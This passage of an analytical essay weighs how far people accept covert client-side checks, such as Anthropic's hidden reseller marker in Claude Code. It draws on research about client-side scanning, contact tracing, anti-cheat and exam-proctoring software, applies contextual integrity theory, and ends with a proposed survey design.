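For an AI developer, stopping resale is closer to fighting tax evasion than to fighting child abuse, because the main harm is lost money. A developer trying to prevent biological attacks could expect more support. But the participants had no information about how many offenders the scanning would catch, so their approval of a purpose is not evidence that they would approve of an ineffective check.

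The survey respondents also had no alternative to consider. *Mental models, expectations and implications of client-side scanning*, based on interviews with 28 experts, found that people often prefer on-device scanning as a response to child abuse material because they see no other option. Support might fall if a survey described a less intrusive method that worked as well.

### Contextual integrity

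Geierhaas and colleagues based their scenarios on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to this theory, people judge a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects confidentiality. Someone who tells a friend about the same illness may instead expect to hear about the friend's problems in return, as *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) explains.

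The theory describes each flow in five parts. The last, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves or the purpose for which it moves.

| Part | A visit to the doctor | The hidden marker in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Programmer |
| Sender | Patient | Client on the programmer's computer |
| Recipient | Doctor | Anthropic |
| Information type | Symptoms | Results of tests on the time zone and server address |
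| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Without notice, to find resellers |

An acceptable flow of information can become unacceptable when one part of it changes. A programmer may be happy for the client to use the computer's time zone to tell the model the date, but object if the client uses it to look for resellers. That objection is to how the time zone is used, so it stands even though a time zone is hardly a secret.

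Researchers test the theory by asking different people versions of the same question with different details. *Stop the Spread* (2022), a study of Covid-19 vaccination certificates, varied who asked to see a certificate, who had to show it, and why. Each participant rated three of 21 examples, chosen at random. If ratings change when only the recipient changes, the change of recipient is probably the cause.

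Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, used this method for smart home devices. They first described flows of information without conditions, then added one condition at a time. Saying that the owner had consented, that the owner would be notified, or that there was an emergency changed the average rating significantly in at least 85% of cases. Saying that the information was anonymous, that nobody would store it, or that the owner would get a discount did so in fewer than 10%.

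These percentages count how often a condition made a detectable difference, not how large the difference was. They still suggest that some common defences of a check would persuade few people. A developer might say that its check reports only a few bits and deletes them quickly, but assurances like these hardly affected the ratings. Asking users first would probably persuade more people.

### Recipients, accuracy and benefits

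Contact-tracing apps were a large natural test of monitoring software that people could refuse. The apps recorded which other phones had been nearby and warned the user if the owner of one of those phones later tested positive. Researchers in several countries asked what kind of app people would install.

*Decentralized is not risk-free* (2020) described six designs for contact-tracing apps to 208 Americans, with the risks and benefits of each, and most preferred a central server. They were more willing to let an authority know who they were than to let technically skilled users work out who was ill. Many privacy specialists, by contrast, favoured decentralised apps, in which the phones did the matching and no authority held a central record. People's preferences about who should receive the result of an AI client's check might also surprise specialists.

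That survey let people compare designs, which draws attention to the differences. *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?* (2020) instead showed each participant a single app, because most regions had only one. Across participants, the app differed in how it worked and in whether a health authority, a large technology company, or the participant's employer or school had built it. This is closer to installing an AI client, where a person sees one program and decides whether to use it.

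In *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* (2020), more than 60% of participants said they were likely to use a contact-tracing app that detected contacts accurately. When the description raised doubts about accuracy, the figure fell to 31% in one case and 26% in another. A developer that reports strong support for its check should therefore state what error rate it described to respondents.

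Visible benefits can raise acceptance. *Towards Mass Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) used conjoint analysis, in which people judge whole packages of features and researchers calculate how much each feature matters to them. Its 300 German participants supported the privacy protections that most European apps already had. In simulations, adding services useful to the user increased adoption.

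Players of online games clearly stand to benefit from anti-cheat software. In PlaySafe ID's *Gaming's Cheating Crisis Report 2025* (2025), a survey of 2,013 players in the United States and Britain, 80% had encountered cheating and 42% had considered giving up a game because of it. According to the report, 73% would be happy to verify themselves "in order to play without cheaters".

PlaySafe ID sells identity checks, so it benefits from that result. The question also describes a game with no cheaters, which no current product can deliver. Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for every game they examined. If players react to doubts about effectiveness as the contact-tracing participants did, a realistic question would get a much lower figure. Verifying a player's identity is also different from monitoring their computer.

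Independent research on players' opinions is scarce. In *Cheating and anti cheat system action impacts on user experience*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, van de Ven surveyed players about cheats and anti-cheat systems and noted that researchers rarely take the player's perspective. Players may know little about what they have accepted. Alangari and Alharbi cite a legal analysis which found that most game policies mention anti-cheat software only vaguely and don't disclose that it runs in the kernel or may take screenshots.

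An average can also hide a group that is affected more than others. HIIT's *One in four internet users are overwhelmed by the clutter* describes a 2023 study of data collection in online games, which found that women were affected most and often concealed their gender. Janne Lindqvist, who co-wrote the study, wants games to let players opt out of invasive collection. Geierhaas and colleagues warn that their own survey has a similar limitation, because a representative sample contains few members of the minorities that governments are most likely to target.

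### Exams and consent under pressure

Students who take exams at home often have to install software that watches for cheating. It may lock the browser, record the screen and webcam, or let a supervisor watch live. For *Examining the Examiners*, Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021) surveyed 102 people in the United States who had taken such an exam, most of them during the pandemic.

Overall, 45% of respondents were comfortable with the monitoring of their exam and 37% were uncomfortable. Comfort depended heavily on the method. About half were comfortable with a locked browser, but only about a quarter with webcam or screen recording, and they liked monitoring of their browser history least. Online monitoring struck 52% as too invasive, and about as many were at least somewhat concerned about installing the software.

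About 63% of students said the software made them less likely to cheat, although 60% said they could still cheat, for example by using a second device.

The researchers also read 613 reviews of eight monitoring programs in Google's Chrome Web Store. 83% of reviewers were negative and 55% mentioned privacy. By the end of 2020 the average rating had fallen to 1.02 stars, where 1 is the lowest possible. Responses to the survey were much less negative because it also reached students who had no strong feelings. Ordinary Claude Code customers may likewise be less angry than the people who complain about it online.

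All the students in the survey had taken at least one monitored exam, but that doesn't necessarily mean they accepted the monitoring. 97% had been required to use the software, usually by their instructor, and 56% would have preferred a traditional exam. The survey could not include students who had refused and dropped the course.

Consent of this kind is weak evidence of legitimacy. A student who clicks "I agree" ten minutes before an exam has shown that they would rather be monitored than fail, not that the monitoring is fair or necessary. They would probably have agreed to a much more intrusive program. The pandemic added to the pressure, and Balash and colleagues expected it to have made students more accepting of monitoring.

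Some students also assumed their university had checked the software. Five gave this as the reason they weren't worried, and one wrote that the university wouldn't use a dangerous program. Balash and colleagues warn that a contract with a university can make software seem safer than it is. They recommend involving students in choosing the software, using as little monitoring as possible, and installing standalone programs only on computers the university provides.

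Programmers can face similar pressure from an employer who chooses their tools. In a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, two-thirds of developers said most programmers in their organisation already used AI tools, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). An employee who would lose their job by refusing a check is in much the same position as the student. Staying with a tool is better evidence of acceptance when the user is a freelancer who can easily switch to an equally good one.

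### What people say and what they do

The exam survey shows that concern doesn't always lead to action. Of 65 students who had to install a browser extension, 31 said they had removed or disabled it afterwards, and 30 said they had not. Some of these extensions had extensive access. Proctorio's asked for 22 permissions, and Honorlock's could activate on any web page whose address matched certain patterns, even when the student wasn't taking an exam.

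By contrast, 32 of the 36 students who had installed a separate program removed it. Students may have kept extensions more often because these sit inside the browser and are easy to forget. If so, their failure to remove extensions is better evidence of how visible the software was than of whether they accepted it.

Programmers' attitudes to AI tools show a similar gap. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports on a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 2025, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the results, up from 31% a year earlier. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports on a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software. In that survey, 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always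 checked it before adding it to a project.

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had about 30,900 responses. Nearly half of respondents trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it with important decisions, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). These answers concern the quality of AI tools' output. Someone can distrust the code a tool writes and still trust the company behind it with their data, or the reverse.

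Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. In 2026, 17.2% of the respondents did not use AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, while in the JetBrains survey 4% of employed developers used none at work. The questions differ slightly, but part of the gap probably comes from differences in who answered.

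Reported use of Claude Code grew during the disputes of 2026. JetBrains found that 18% of professional developers used it at work in January and 39% in its next survey, from May to July, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026). Many respondents will have answered before the hidden marker became public on 30 June, so the increase is weak evidence of how they reacted to it.

Stack Overflow's survey ran from June to August, so it covers more of the period after the discovery. Almost equal shares of respondents were using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at the time, but 49% wanted to use Anthropic's in 2027 and 32% wanted to use OpenAI's. These figures don't show that the marker drove many programmers away, or how many stayed because they thought it was harmless, because their employer paid for the tool, or because they had never heard of the marker.

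People who object to a check may also look for a way around it, as OpenCode's users did after Anthropic blocked outside harnesses. Others put up with it. A PC Gamer columnist who dislikes kernel-level anti-cheat software suggested that players stop spending money on games that use it, then admitted in *According to experts on kernel level anticheat, two things are abundantly clear* that he wouldn't stop playing two of them.

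### From these studies to AI clients

The study closest to attestation in AI products is *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), which explained trusted execution environments to people without technical training. Some of its scenarios involved AI, but the technology in them was meant to protect people's data, whereas client attestation checks up on the customer. Even so, when participants were invited to comment further, 392 of the 660 comments mentioned something that made the person feel their data would be unsafe, and 249 mentioned something that made it feel safe.

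The other studies are only partial substitutes for research on AI clients. The German survey asked about software that reports on its owner, but that software searched private pictures and messages for evidence of crimes, while a client check usually reads settings to enforce a company's terms. Anti-cheat software uses some of the same technical methods, but honest players can see its benefit, whereas an honest Claude Code customer would hardly notice if Anthropic caught more resellers.

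The order of people's preferences is therefore more likely to carry over than the percentages. People will probably accept a check more readily if it prevents serious harm and they have agreed to it. But although 38% of German respondents approved of scanning against tax evasion, the share of programmers who would accept a check against resale may differ.

A direct study could use the same method as the smart-home survey. For example, it could vary four things:

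- **Information.** The client sends a signed statement that it is unmodified, the server address, or a list of running programs.
- **Recipient.** The result goes to the AI developer, the user's employer or an independent auditor.
- **Purpose.** The check is meant to stop resale, prevent help with biological weapons, or detect someone else using the customer's account.
- **Condition.** The client sends the result secretly, after telling the user, or only if the user agrees.

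This gives 3⁴ = 81 versions. If 1,200 programmers each rated six of them, every version would receive about 89 ratings. To learn what people do as well as what they say, a developer could offer new customers two equally good clients, one with the check and one without, and count how many chose each. Customers who could refuse the check without losing anything would provide much better evidence of acceptance than students facing an exam.

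It would be harder to find out how many false positives people would tolerate. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) notes that a five-point scale is too coarse to distinguish between similar numbers of errors. Asking about one number at a time also wastes information, because someone who accepts ten errors would presumably accept nine. Researchers could instead ask each programmer for the highest rate of wrongly flagged customers they would accept, first if the developer asked flagged customers for an explanation and then if it closed their accounts.
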